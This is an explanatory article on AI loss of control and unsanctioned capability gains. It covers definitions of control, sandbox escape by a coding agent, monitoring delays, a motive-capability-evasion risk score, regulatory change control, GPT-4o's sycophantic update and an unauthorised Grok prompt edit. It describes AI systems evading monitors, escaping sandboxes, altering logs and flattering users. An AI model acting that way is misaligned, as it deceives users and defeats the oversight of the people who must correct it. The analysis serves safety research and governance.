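Many people would say that the company is still in control because it can stop the agent whenever it likes. The Eurasia Review opinion piece *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* (2026) proposes a standard of this kind for military AI, under which accountable people must be able to prevent, interrupt or contain consequential actions outside the system's authorised scope within the time the mission requires. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) uses a comparable test for AI systems inside the companies that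 develop them, based on whether people can constrain, audit, reverse or halt the changes an AI makes in time to prevent serious harm. Neither test requires a full list of what the system can do.

People routinely control others without knowing everything they can do. Chin and colleagues describe a delivery company that directs its drivers through routes, schedules and bonuses. The company presumably does not know which of its drivers can pick locks, and nobody would say it has lost control of its deliveries.

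Leveson's book also gives this view some support. She distinguishes passive controls, which protect by being present, from active ones, which must act to protect. In one of her examples, the circuit for a high-power outlet runs through the door in front of it, so opening the door cuts the power without anyone having to notice that it is open. The software company could get similar protection by running the agent on a machine with no network connection. If the agent broke out of the sandbox, it still could not reach other machines.

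Passive controls still depend on what their designers knew when they built them. A fence works with nobody watching, but the farmer had to guess how high the animals could jump. The sandbox is the same kind of barrier, and the company misjudged what the system could do.

Active controls are more vulnerable when designers do not know what a system can do. Leveson says these controls must detect a problem, measure it, interpret the measurement and respond before a loss occurs. Carlucci and colleagues found that Anthropic and OpenAI describe reviewing their agents' work after a session has ended. The researchers also question whether a monitoring delay of 30 minutes is short enough, given how fast agents act. Their analysis classes an order to stop the AI as unsafe if it comes after the harmful output.

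The company's off switch works, but staff may have no reason to press it until the agent has gone. If control means the power to correct a system, designers can keep it without knowing everything the system can do, provided that a barrier holds regardless of the agent's skill or that people would notice its actions in time. Some unknown abilities, such as writing Welsh verse, threaten neither condition, but an unknown ability to alter logs could defeat most active controls at once.

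### Does every release count?

If an unknown capability counted as a loss of control, almost every release of a general model would be one, even when nobody has had trouble with the model. Developers specify only a small share of such a model's abilities and discover many of the others late or never.

Defenders of the broad view can reply that only abilities bearing on a safety limit matter. Carlucci and colleagues offer a way to apply this idea. They used three safety-engineering methods to analyse a coding agent at a generic AI developer, which they reconstructed from public documents. One of the eight hazards they identified is that safeguards do not match the deployed model's actual capabilities or autonomy. They derived two requirements from this hazard. The first is that safeguards must match or exceed the model's capabilities at all times. The second is that if the capabilities outgrow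 the safeguards, the organisation's controls must detect the mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or narrow what the model may do.

The reply disposes of Welsh verse easily, and it catches the sandbox escape. It has more trouble with three other kinds of case.

Whether an ability bears on a safety limit depends on where people use the system. Leveson argues that safety is a property of a whole system in its setting, so nobody can judge it by inspecting one component. Skill at writing persuasive letters threatens no safety limit in a coding agent, but it might in an agent that handles a bank's complaints. If a company moved its agent from coding to complaints, the skill would become relevant to safety without having changed. It would be odd to say that the company lost control in the move if it had supervised the agent closely throughout.

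General skills are also hard to separate from dangerous ones. An agent that is very good at finding bugs is probably good at finding the bugs that would let it escape a sandbox. If every such skill counts, the restriction to safety limits excludes less than it first appears to, and most releases of strong coding models would again count as loss of control.

Some limits have never been written down. Leveson observes that designers who fail to anticipate a situation may also fail to anticipate what information operators will need in it. A company that never imagined an ability can't have decided whether it exceeds a limit. Investigators can work out afterwards whether it does, but staff can't use that test to detect a problem as it happens.

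The reply therefore keeps the broad view from being absurd, but it also changes what the view establishes. In the hazard analysis that Carlucci and colleagues use, a hazard is a state that leads to a loss when combined with the worst surrounding conditions. They list a mismatch between safeguards and capabilities as a hazard, and people's loss of control over the company's code and infrastructure as one of the resulting losses. If an agent could leave its sandbox, that would be a hazard, one step short of loss of control.

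Barrett and colleagues start from the same theory but would probably reach a different conclusion. They reason that control is lost when a system with controls comes to operate outside its safety constraints. The theory doesn't determine which constraint to write, and the answer depends on that choice. If the constraint is "the agent must not leave the sandbox", the company still has control, whereas if it is "safeguards must always match the agent's capabilities", the company lost control when the ability appeared.

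An approved upgrade can create the same hazard as an unsanctioned capability gain. Carlucci and colleagues warn of a "model swap discontinuity", in which a developer upgrades the model inside an agent but leaves the monitoring tuned to the old one. They have not confirmed that this happens in practice. Doing so would require operational data that only developers have.

### Control as setting and achieving goals

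Chin and colleagues think many writers discuss losing control without saying what control is. On their definition, people are in control if they can choose goals they have a realistic chance of reaching, and then reach them reliably. The outcome must also depend on what they do. A goal is a desired state of the world, or a set of such states. For example, people don't control the sunrise, which happens whatever they do, or the result of a fair lottery, which they can't reliably win.

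They name four things that a person or group needs in order to be in control:

- the ability to set goals and change them;
- a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening;
- enough capacity to counter whatever disturbs the plan, which they call "requisite variety";
- sufficient agreement between the goals of the different parts.

This account focuses on the people around an AI rather than the AI itself. People can lose control without any AI gaining it, as when AI-generated fake evidence overwhelms a court. They can also keep control of what they care about without directly controlling an AI. An unsanctioned capability is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for loss of control on this account.

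The software company wants to ship its product and keep its code secret, and it achieves both goals if the agent never uses its ability to leave the sandbox. But the definition also requires reliability, which Chin and colleagues specify can't come from random chance alone. They give the example of a heating system that can warm a room in mild weather but not in a blizzard. Its owner may stay comfortable all winter if no blizzard comes, but the system still lacks the capacity to do its job.

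If a system never uses an ability, whether control has been lost should then depend on why the system never uses it. The company is in control of its secrets if the agent is very unlikely to try, or if other barriers would protect the code. If the agent just hasn't yet met a task that gives it a reason to leave, the secrets have been safe only by luck. This is an inference from the definition given by Chin and colleagues, who don't discuss unused abilities in these terms.

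They add that control is relative to a person or group and to a level of goal. The company has failed at the lower-level goal of having a sandbox that its agent can't escape, but it may still achieve the higher-level goal of secrecy. Asking whether the company has lost control is therefore incomplete until someone specifies the goal.

### Motive, capability and evasion

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, offer a way to put numbers on the difference between having an ability and being likely to misuse it. They borrow from theories of crime, which explain harmful conduct by a combination of motivation, capability and weak control. Their score is a product of three factors,

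L = M × C × E,

where M is misaligned motive, C is harm-enabling capability and E is the ability to evade monitoring. Motive includes self-preservation and power-seeking, but also sycophancy, which is a tendency to seek people's approval at the expense of truth or safety. Capability covers autonomy, cyberattacks, and knowledge relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Evasion includes deception and sabotage.

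Because the score is the product of C, M and E, it stays at zero if M or E is zero, whatever the system can do. If both are above zero, a new capability raises the score even before the system uses it. For instance, with M and E both at 0.3, an increase in C from 0.4 to 0.8 doubles the score from 0.036 to 0.072. Under the framework, this increase counts as movement towards loss of control, but not as loss of control itself.

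Huang and colleagues tested 13 models on 29 tasks and compared the scores with their failure rates in 400 simulated cases. A case counted as a failure only if the agent completed the risky objective and a monitoring model missed it. The correlation between each model's overall score and its average failure rate was 0.84, but it fell to 0.57 when they compared individual models on individual scenarios. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capabilities, but GPT-5.2 failed much less often, which supports the claim that capability alone doesn't determine the risk.

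The evidence is weaker on what a system would do uninstructed. In one published example, the system prompt told the agent to archive a piece of malicious code in a hidden folder, so the agent was partly following instructions when it failed. Evading a monitor also raises both the scores and the failure rates, so some correlation between them is unsurprising. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested simulations rather than real losses of control, and that simply multiplying the factors leaves finer interactions between them unexplored.

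C includes only the capabilities that testers measured, so it can miss unsanctioned ones. If nobody tests whether the coding agent can leave its sandbox, that ability may not raise the score, and the company will see a reassuringly low number. The company can use the framework to show why a known ability is not yet a loss of control, but not to rule out danger from abilities it doesn't know about.

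### What each kind of mistake costs

A broad definition produces false alarms. If every unapproved ability that touches a safety limit counts as a loss of control, the companies that test most thoroughly will report the most losses, which gives the others a reason to test less. Staff may also stop paying attention to alarms. Carlucci and colleagues describe how a company might gradually remove monitoring rules that have never caught a real problem, while exceptions to its permissions accumulate. A broad definition also makes the term less precise. Eurasia Review warns that "loss of control" already covers very different events, from an incorrect recommendation to a system that nobody can bring back under control.

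A strict definition has the opposite fault. Huang and colleagues note that loss of control is fully observable only after people can no longer reliably contain the system or shut it down, when it may be too late to prevent. A company that waited for such proof would discover the flaws in its sandbox only after the system had escaped.

A little arithmetic shows why neither cost settles the matter. Let p be the probability that an ability really threatens a safety limit, c the cost of a false alarm and d the cost of missing a real threat. Raising the alarm is worthwhile when

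p > c / (c + d).

If a missed threat is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the company should act on anything above a 1% chance. But at a 1% chance, 99 alarms in 100 are false, and staff who start to ignore them may miss the real one too. The threshold should also be higher for an agent that might send an unwanted email than for one that might disable a power grid, because missing the second threat would do far more harm.

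It is probably better to act early and wait to call the situation a loss of control. Eurasia Review's proposal supports this approach by separating three findings. If a system exceeded its authority, that is a boundary violation. If people could not contain it in time, operational control failed. If the evidence is missing or unreliable, control is unverified, and the organisation should reduce the system's permissions in proportion to the uncertainty. The software company falls into the third category, so it can cut the agent's network access and test the sandbox without declaring a loss of control. However, the proposal comes from an opinion piece and does not test whether organisations would cut permissions because evidence is missing.

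### Five questions on which a verdict turns

The disagreements above can be reduced to five questions. The list was drawn up for this reference and is not a published test. Whether anyone knew of the ability is not a separate question, because ignorance matters through its effects. People cannot approve an ability they have not found, and they will struggle to limit it.

1. Did the ability change? The coding agent may have gained the ability to leave its sandbox last week, or it may have had it since training. In the second case the company's model was wrong from the start, and a search for a recent cause will find nothing.
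2. Does it last? If the ability disappears when the session ends, the company has to deal with one session. If it is in the weights or in saved code, every later session may have it.
3. Was it outside what was approved? Someone may have tested and accepted the ability, forbidden it, or never thought about it.
4. Did the system use it without instruction? Definitions based on events turn on this. For Chin and colleagues and for Huang and colleagues, the likelihood of such use matters even if it has not happened.
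5. Can people still limit or remove it? They may be able to delete the ability, block its use, or only switch off the whole system. They also need to be able to do so in time.

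## What makes a change in capability authorised?

A change in capability is authorised when someone entitled to accept it knew what it was and accepted it under a procedure stated in advance. A company can follow such a procedure and still release abilities that nobody examined, so an approved update can contain unauthorised abilities.

### An approved update, step by step

Suppose the retailer whose customer-support agent could pick up a refund procedure from its own notes decides that it wants the agent to issue refunds after all. An approved update would go roughly like this:

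1. An employee proposes that the agent should pay refunds of up to £50 on returned goods. The proposal also lists what the agent must still be unable to do, such as refund the same order twice.
2. An engineer records the exact version of everything that will run: the model, the prompt, the tools, the stored notes and the account's permissions. The name of the model alone is not enough.
3. Testers run the old and new versions on the same cases, with the old version's results as the baseline. They include tasks that should not have changed, such as answering questions about deliveries.
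4. A named manager reads the results and accepts or rejects the update. The record shows which weaknesses she accepted.
5. The retailer releases the update to 1% of its customers, having decided beforehand which results would make it stop.
6. Engineers keep the old version ready and have practised going back to it.

Rolling back to the old version doesn't recover money that the new one paid out. Part of the ability also survives the rollback if the old version loads notes that the agent wrote while the new one was running. The engineers therefore need a copy of the old notes as well as the old software.

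### What the manager approved

The manager approved a list of changes and a set of test results. The new version may also turn out to be good at talking customers out of returning things. That ability is sanctioned if testers noticed it and she accepted it. If nobody tested for it, the ability is unsanctioned even though the update is approved.

She might have signed a form that accepts "version 4 and everything in it". That would make her responsible for the release and show that she accepted the risk of unknown abilities, but not that she accepted the ability to talk customers out of returns, since she didn't know it existed.

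A rule that required separate approval for every ability, even the ability to write Welsh verse, would stop all releases. An approval procedure therefore needs a way to identify which changes require a separate decision. Regulators of medical devices, vehicles and aircraft have had to write rules for doing this.

### A patient monitor inside and outside its plan

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows a manufacturer to seek approval for future changes to an AI device when it seeks approval for the device itself, by submitting a predetermined change control plan. According to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the plan should describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and assess their benefits and risks. The plan should also include the pass marks for the tests, so the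 manufacturer can't choose them after seeing the results.

According to the law firm Ballard Spahr's (2025) summary of the August 2025 edition of the guidance, an internal record is enough if the plan lists a change and the manufacturer carries it out exactly as the plan requires. Otherwise the ordinary rules for modified devices apply, and the manufacturer must usually make a new submission.

One of the FDA's hypothetical devices is an intensive care monitor. It uses an AI model to check signals such as heart rhythm, blood pressure and blood oxygen for patterns that occur when a patient is becoming unstable, and sounds an alarm if it finds them. The manufacturer plans to retrain the model on more data so that it gives fewer false alarms without losing much sensitivity (the share of real episodes it catches).

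The plan allows for a small loss of sensitivity, called a non-inferiority margin. If s₀ is the original device's sensitivity, s₁ the retrained one's and m the margin, the tests must show that

s₁ > s₀ − m.

Testers usually require the whole confidence interval for the change in sensitivity, s₁ − s₀, to lie above −m, where m is the allowed margin. The FDA gives no values for these variables, so the numbers here are illustrative. With a sensitivity of 90% and a margin of 2 percentage points, a measured loss of 0.5 points passes if the interval runs from −1.4 to +0.4. The same measured loss fails if a smaller trial gives an interval from −2.3 to +1.3, because the true loss could then exceed the 2 points the plan allows.

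In the FDA's first scenario, the manufacturer retrains the model and tests it as planned. False alarms fall significantly and sensitivity stays within the margin. The manufacturer updates the labelling, tells users and records the change, but does not need to make a new submission.

In the second scenario, the manufacturer retrains the model to improve its sensitivity. Sensitivity and false alarms both stay the same, but the manufacturer notices that the model can now predict instability before it begins, and wants to advertise this. The FDA says the manufacturer needs a new submission, because the plan did not include prediction or any method for testing it. On a strict reading, the retrained model also missed the plan's goal, since its false alarms had not fallen, but the FDA does not rely on that.

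This second scenario is very close to an unsanctioned capability gain. The manufacturer had permission to retrain and followed the data and training procedures, but an ability appeared that nobody had planned and that the permission did not cover.

The scenario is less helpful if the manufacturer ships the model without making a new claim about the device, because the FDA's reasoning starts from such a claim. The ability would be unsanctioned either way, and it would still matter on the ward. If alarms started to sound for patients who looked stable, nurses might well take them for false alarms.

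Whether a change is authorised depends on how it is made as well as on its result. In another FDA example, a manufacturer's plan allows it to retrain software that recommends ventilator settings, but the manufacturer has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in the plan, so it needs a new submission.

The monitor's plan compares each new version with the original device rather than with the version before it. This prevents a series of small, permitted changes from adding up to one the plan would not allow. If each comparison were with the previous version, five updates could each lose 1.5 points of sensitivity and pass, and sensitivity would fall from 90% to 82.5%. Compared with the original device, the second of those updates would fail.

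The guidance also allows plans for devices that update themselves automatically. This provision was largely untried when the FDA issued the 2024 text. According to Healthcare Dive, an FDA official said the agency had not yet authorised any adaptive AI device.

### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The EU applies a similar idea to "high-risk" AI systems, which include many medical devices and tools for screening job applicants. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial conformity assessment, the process of showing that a system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with those requirements or alter the intended purpose for which the provider assessed it. *Article 43* requires a new conformity assessment after such a change.

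Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after release: a change to such a system or its performance is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance and included it in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page, which explains the purpose of the rule, says the provider must also have assessed the change, and describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". A hiring tool that becomes better at ranking applicants fits that description. If the tool starts to predict which applicants will join a trade union, it has gained a new function, so the exception seems a poor fit.

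Providers still have considerable freedom to decide how broadly to define the initial assessment. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, points out that this is a strategic choice. A provider that foresees a wide range of changes will face fewer new assessments later, but the system's learning must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment.

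In CERRE's worked cases, a retailer buys a tool for ranking job applicants, then uses it to judge existing staff for promotion and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. If the initial assessment did not anticipate these changes, they are probably a substantial modification. It is harder to classify a routine retraining on the last twelve months of applications that slightly shifts results between demographic groups, or a change to the shortlist cut-off through the vendor's own settings page. Changing the cut-off may alter the risk without any new code or data.

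The definition in Article 3(23) does not specify who or what makes the change, so an agent that rewrites its own saved tools could in principle substantially modify itself. The definition does require a change, however, so it does not cover an unexpected ability that users discover in an unaltered system. Other duties may still apply in that case, because providers of high-risk systems must collect and review experience from use and correct problems they find.

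The Act bases a system's "intended purpose" on the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. A new ability that nobody advertises does not change that purpose, so the question is then whether the ability affects compliance, for example by making the system less accurate or harder to oversee.

These rules have had little testing in practice. CERRE notes that the 2026 amendments to the Act postponed compliance with the high-risk requirements to late 2027 or 2028.

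### Vehicles and aircraft

Vehicle regulation puts more emphasis on identification. UN Regulation 156 requires manufacturers to manage software updates through a certified system. Software relevant to a vehicle's legal approval can carry an identification number, the RXSWIN, which an inspector can read from the vehicle. When an update requires a new or extended approval, the manufacturer must change the number. If an over-the-air update fails partway through, the vehicle must be able to return to the previous version or enter a safe state.

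The regulation also requires the manufacturer to have a process for working out whether an update will add, alter or enable functions that were absent or disabled when the vehicle was approved. This process directly checks for new functions, rather than for compliance or advertising. But the manufacturer applies it to updates, and nobody can use an identification number to detect an ability that develops while the number stays the same.

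European aviation guidance avoids the problem by excluding learning during operation. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers models that developers train beforehand and freeze at approval, so an applicant can't use it to justify an aircraft system that learns in service. This stricter limit is easier to enforce than a list of what a system may learn, but the aircraft loses any benefit that learning could have offered.

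### When developers must test a general-purpose model again

All of these approaches compare a changed system with the version that was assessed. As CERRE observes, a general-purpose system usually has no initial conformity assessment that fixes its purpose, so the comparison has no baseline. Rules for general-purpose models rely on other triggers.

The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 cover companies that modify someone else's model. According to CERRE's summary, a company can become the provider of a new model if it significantly changes the original's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines' rough indicator of such a change is that the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, that means more than 10²⁵.

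The compute used to modify a model is easy to calculate but is a poor measure of what the model has gained. A brief round of training on laboratory protocols could add a dangerous skill while using a tiny fraction of the threshold, and adding a new tool requires no training at all. The Commission's research service, the JRC, has examined measuring the change in behaviour instead, either by comparing capability profiles and individual answers or by using proxies based on how someone altered the model. Comparing individual answers can reveal changes that don't show up in a total score. For example, if the old model gets the first 70 questions of a 100-question test right and the new one gets the last 70 right, both score 70% but their results differ on 60 questions.

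The EU's code of practice has the broadest triggers. Signatories must update their report on a model when they have reasonable grounds to believe that their case for accepting its risks no longer holds. The grounds include a material change in the model's capabilities, for instance through further training, new tools or more computation per answer. They also include serious incidents, better evaluation methods, and other developments that show the original assessment to be materially inaccurate. These last grounds can cover an ability that someone discovers after release, even if the developer has not updated the model.

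Developers' frameworks differ in which changes they cover. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers new frontier models, significant changes in how the company deploys an existing model, and incremental updates with unexpectedly large gains in capability. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* requires a further assessment when a later version of a model has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. In both frameworks, the triggers start from something the company does. Staff could treat a surprising discovery about an unchanged model as a reason to test again, but neither framework clearly requires them to.

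The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computation, or once six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated. The time limit was crude, but it allowed for the fact that testers can get better at bringing out abilities while a model stays the same. The version that replaced it in February 2026 relies on regular risk reports. A fixed schedule has the advantage that nobody needs to suspect a new ability before looking for one.

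### An approved update with an unwanted effect

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed doubtful plans and encouraged angry or impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) describes a release that went through most of the proper steps. The new version did well on standard tests, and people seemed to like it in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released it. The company later thought that several changes had combined to cause the sycophancy, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

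The update that OpenAI authorised made the model more flattering, which nobody had authorised. The process failed at the third and fourth steps, where the tests didn't measure the flattery and the decision-makers gave more weight to the figures than to the testers' unease. OpenAI had kept the old version, so it could reverse the update, although the withdrawal took about a day.

People chose the training signals, ran the training and released the result, so this was not a case of an AI system acquiring a capability for itself. It is also unclear whether the model gained any capability, because earlier versions could already flatter users if asked. The update changed the model's disposition, making it more likely to flatter people who hadn't asked.

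### A change that nobody approved

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, answers questions in public on the social network X. On 14 May 2025, it began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to posts about unrelated subjects.

xAI explained that someone had made an unauthorised modification to the bot's system prompt, the standing instructions that the software adds to every conversation. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. According to xAI, it broke company policy, and whoever made it had got around the review process for prompts. The company said it would publish Grok's prompts, stop employees from changing them without review and have staff monitor the bot's answers around the clock.

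In this case there was no acceptable proposal, and nobody entitled to approve the change had done so. But a person made the change, and Grok's weights played no part in it. The model could already write about South Africa, and it did so because of its instructions. An outsider who saw only the answers could easily have concluded that the system had developed a political obsession of its own, but the record of changes to the prompt indicated that a person was responsible.

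Both companies could explain what had happened within days, largely because they had a previous version to compare with and restore. An agent that continually rewrites its own notes may have no previous version unless someone keeps copies.

### Who can authorise a change when several parties are involved

A model developer probably supplied the model inside the retailer's agent. The retailer connected it to the shop's systems, and customers give the agent requests. Each controls part of what the agent can do, and none can approve everything.

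The developer can approve a new version of the model, but it doesn't know what that version will do when connected to this retailer's payment system. The retailer can approve the connection, but it can't inspect the weights and depends on the developer to share test results. A customer can ask for a refund, but that doesn't authorise the agent to pay it. The agent's ability to pay refunds therefore needs approval from both the developer and the retailer, and the retailer shouldn't treat the developer's approval of a new model as its own.

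Under EU law, a third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system, or puts another system to a high-risk use, becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. Under amendments adopted in 2026, the original provider stops being the provider of that particular system. It must still help the new provider with documentation, technical access, and information about known limitations and failure modes, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

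The word "known" limits how much this helps with unsanctioned capabilities, because a provider can't pass on information about an ability it has missed. CERRE also finds that modifiers have no direct duty to tell the original provider about their changes, and a provider that sells access to a model over the internet may be unable to see how customers use the model. The provider could go on improving a skill without knowing that a customer has made it dangerous.

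CERRE describes a hospital where everyone follows the rules and an unapproved change still occurs. One vendor's system estimates each patient's risk before surgery. Another vendor's system monitors patients afterwards and uses that estimate to set how readily it raises an alarm. The first vendor recalibrates its system on more recent patients, as its approved plan allows, and the estimates become more accurate for elderly people. The second system was validated on the old estimates, so its warnings may get worse even though nobody changed it. The first vendor had authority over only its own product, and the second may not have known there was anything to approve.

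This case suggests that the hospital should approve changes to the combined system. It is the only party that can see both products at work, though it may lack the staff or the data to test them together. Whoever combines several systems can at least demand notice of updates and repeat a few tests after each one.

Agents make the allocation even harder. CERRE gives the example of a general-purpose agent connected to a company's information systems that begins to carry out high-risk activities on its own while pursuing a broader task. No operator chose that use, but the Act's rule depends on identifying a person who changed the system's purpose. CERRE considers the rule poorly suited to a purpose that emerges from the system's own behaviour.

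### Does permission to learn cover everything learned?

The retailer could argue, with some justification, that by approving the note-taking feature it approved whatever the agent learned. A learning system is useful because nobody has to specify each lesson, and a manager who had to approve every note would be better off without the feature. Employers also accept that trainees will learn things that aren't in any syllabus.

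Regulated fields don't accept the argument in that general form. The FDA wants specific changes with pass marks, the EU's exception covers changes that the provider determined and assessed beforehand, and the aviation guidance doesn't cover learning in service. The patient monitor shows why such limits matter, because its manufacturer had tests for false alarms and sensitivity, but neither could have established whether its predictions were any good. Permission to learn can reasonably cover improvements that existing tests can measure, but it is much weaker as approval of an ability that would need a new test.

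A company can't list in advance everything a general-purpose agent might learn, but it can limit what the agent's learning may lead to. The retailer might let the agent save any note about products or tone, but require a named person's approval before a note can lead to a payment. It can enforce this rule in the payment system without reading the notes. This works for abilities that require a separate permission. If the agent learns to talk customers out of returning things, it needs only its existing permission to answer their questions, so the retailer will have to test for that ability.

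## How can an ability appear suddenly during training?

A neural network's average error usually falls smoothly during training, but its performance on a particular task can go from very poor to nearly perfect within a small part of a single training run. Researchers have documented this in small models. In many of the best-known reports of sudden abilities, however, much of the apparent suddenness came from how testers scored the answers.

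"Sudden" can mean that a small model fails at a task and a larger one, trained separately, succeeds, in which case no single model has changed. It can also mean that one model fails early in training and succeeds soon afterwards, or that the test score jumps even though the model is improving steadily.

Abilities that appear suddenly are usually called "emergent". *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) points out that researchers also use the word for abilities that nobody specifically trained a model to have, which may grow gradually. This second sense is closer to what makes a capability unsanctioned, since a developer may have planned an ability that appears suddenly, and one that grew slowly is still unsanctioned if nobody looked for it. Speed matters mainly because it leaves people less time to notice a new ability.

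### The 2022 claim about larger models

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and gives dozens of examples. On a test of short arithmetic problems, models in OpenAI's GPT-3 family scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters (weights), when the score rose sharply. Google's LaMDA models made the same jump only at 68 billion, so the threshold evidently depends on more than the task.

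One of their examples shows how badly people can misjudge what a larger model will do. Even the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google's later PaLM model, which was of the same general type but had 540 billion parameters, beat chance without any major change in design.

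Wei and colleagues add that developers do not explicitly include these tasks in the first stage of training, so they are unlikely to know everything their models can do.

### How scoring can create a jump

Suppose a test counts a 30-token answer as correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p³⁰.

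| Chance that one token is right | Average number right out of 30 | Chance that all 30 are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 24 | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 27 | 4% |
| 0.95 | 28.5 | 21% |
| 0.98 | 29.4 | 55% |
| 0.99 | 29.7 | 74% |

As per-token accuracy rises from 0.90 to 0.98, the model gains fewer than 2.5 correct tokens per answer, but its score rises from about 4% to about 55%. A tester who saw only the score would think the model had improved dramatically.

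Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made this argument in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* in 2023. They acknowledge that tokens are not really independent, but found that treating them as independent matched the reported jumps quite well. They also attribute apparent jumps to small tests. A model with a 0.1% success rate has about a 90% chance of getting nothing right on a 100-question test, so it looks as though it has no ability.

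They checked the argument on GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, the same outputs showed smooth improvement with model size. When they kept the strict score but added more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. They then examined the jumps other researchers had reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of those jumps appeared under two scoring rules. One requires the whole answer to match exactly, and the other gives credit only if the model's most probable option is the right one.

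Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact matching could disguise steady progress. They found that the loss (the training penalty) on six of their tasks improved even in small models that scored no better than chance. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that some reported emergent abilities are products of the analysis, but they don't claim that language models can't have any.

The reply is a good argument about prediction, but it is less reassuring about danger. Many real-world tasks are also scored strictly. A program with one wrong token may not run, so an attack program with 27 of its 30 tokens correct may be useless, while a fully correct one works. For the company whose coding agent might break out of its sandbox, the change in success rate from 4% to 55% is real. The argument does offer the company a warning sign, since the chance of getting each token right rises well before the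 success rate does. A low success rate is also poor protection if the agent can keep trying. At 4.2% per attempt, an agent making 50 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 88% of the time.

### Grokking

Some jumps remain when researchers use a continuous measure. The most closely studied jump is in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. On a clock with 113 hours, 100 plus 20 makes 7.

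Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer, the type of network used in most language models, to do this kind of addition. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums for 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training set, and tested it on the rest.

The network soon got all its training sums right but failed on unseen ones, because it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 epochs, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

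Nanda and colleagues then worked out how the finished network adds. It turns each number into an angle on a circle and combines the angles with the trigonometric identity

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

It does this at five frequencies, each of which determines how many times the numbers wrap around the circle. Once the researchers knew the frequencies, they could go back through the training run and measure how much the network depended on them. In one test, they removed the five frequencies from the network's output to see how much worse it did on the training sums. In another, they kept only those frequencies to see how well it did without the rest.

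Up to about epoch 1,400, the network was memorising and did not use the circular method. The circular method then formed alongside the memorised answers until epoch 9,400. During this period, removing the five frequencies reduced the network's performance more and more, although its results on unseen sums stayed poor. Those results suddenly improved only when the network lost the memorised answers, between epochs 9,400 and 14,000. The researchers attribute the change largely to weight decay, a training rule that keeps shrinking the weights. This rule favours the circular method because that method solves the task with smaller weights than memorising does.

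Someone testing the network at epoch 9,000 would have reported that it couldn't add numbers it hadn't seen, even though most of the mechanism for doing so had already developed. When an ability "appears" can therefore depend on whether people test a model's answers or inspect its workings.

It is not clear how common this is. The gap between training and test results disappeared when Nanda and colleagues gave the network enough data, and the network did not grok without weight decay or a similar restraint. Their measures took a lot of manual work and worked only for this task. They could construct these measures only after studying the finished network, and they could not predict when the jump would come.

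### Induction heads

Induction heads are an example closer to ordinary language models. An attention head is a component that determines how much each earlier token contributes to a prediction, and an induction head is an attention head that continues patterns. If a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and later "Mrs", the head finds what followed the earlier "Mrs" and makes "Dursley" more likely. It normally relies on another head in an earlier layer, which records which token came before each one.

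Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied 34 transformers using copies saved during training. They measured how much better each model predicted the 500th token of a passage than the 50th, which indicates how well it uses what it has already read. In models with more than one layer, this advantage grew from under 0.15 to about 0.4 (in the same logarithmic units as the training penalty) between the 2.5 billionth and 5 billionth token of training. For a large model, that is perhaps 1–2% of the run. Induction heads formed in the same window. They found no scheduled change in the training settings that could have caused the increase.

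The measure is continuous, so harsh scoring can't explain this jump. The change shows up as a bump in the overall loss, where the gain from a single skill such as arithmetic would be too small to see. The change also made the models worse at some predictions. In the opening of the first *Harry Potter* book, they became better at predicting repeated mentions of the Dursleys but worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because they now gave "Dursley" a higher probability there.

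To test whether the heads caused the improvement, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that one head could do what normally takes two. One-layer models then improved, which they had barely done before, and deeper models improved earlier. Removing induction heads from small models greatly reduced their use of earlier text. The evidence for large models is weaker. It is mostly that the heads formed at the same time as the models improved, and some training runs had only about 15 saved copies to compare.

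### The part played by chance

Two training runs with the same data and settings can produce different abilities because they can start from different random weights. A number called the seed determines those weights.

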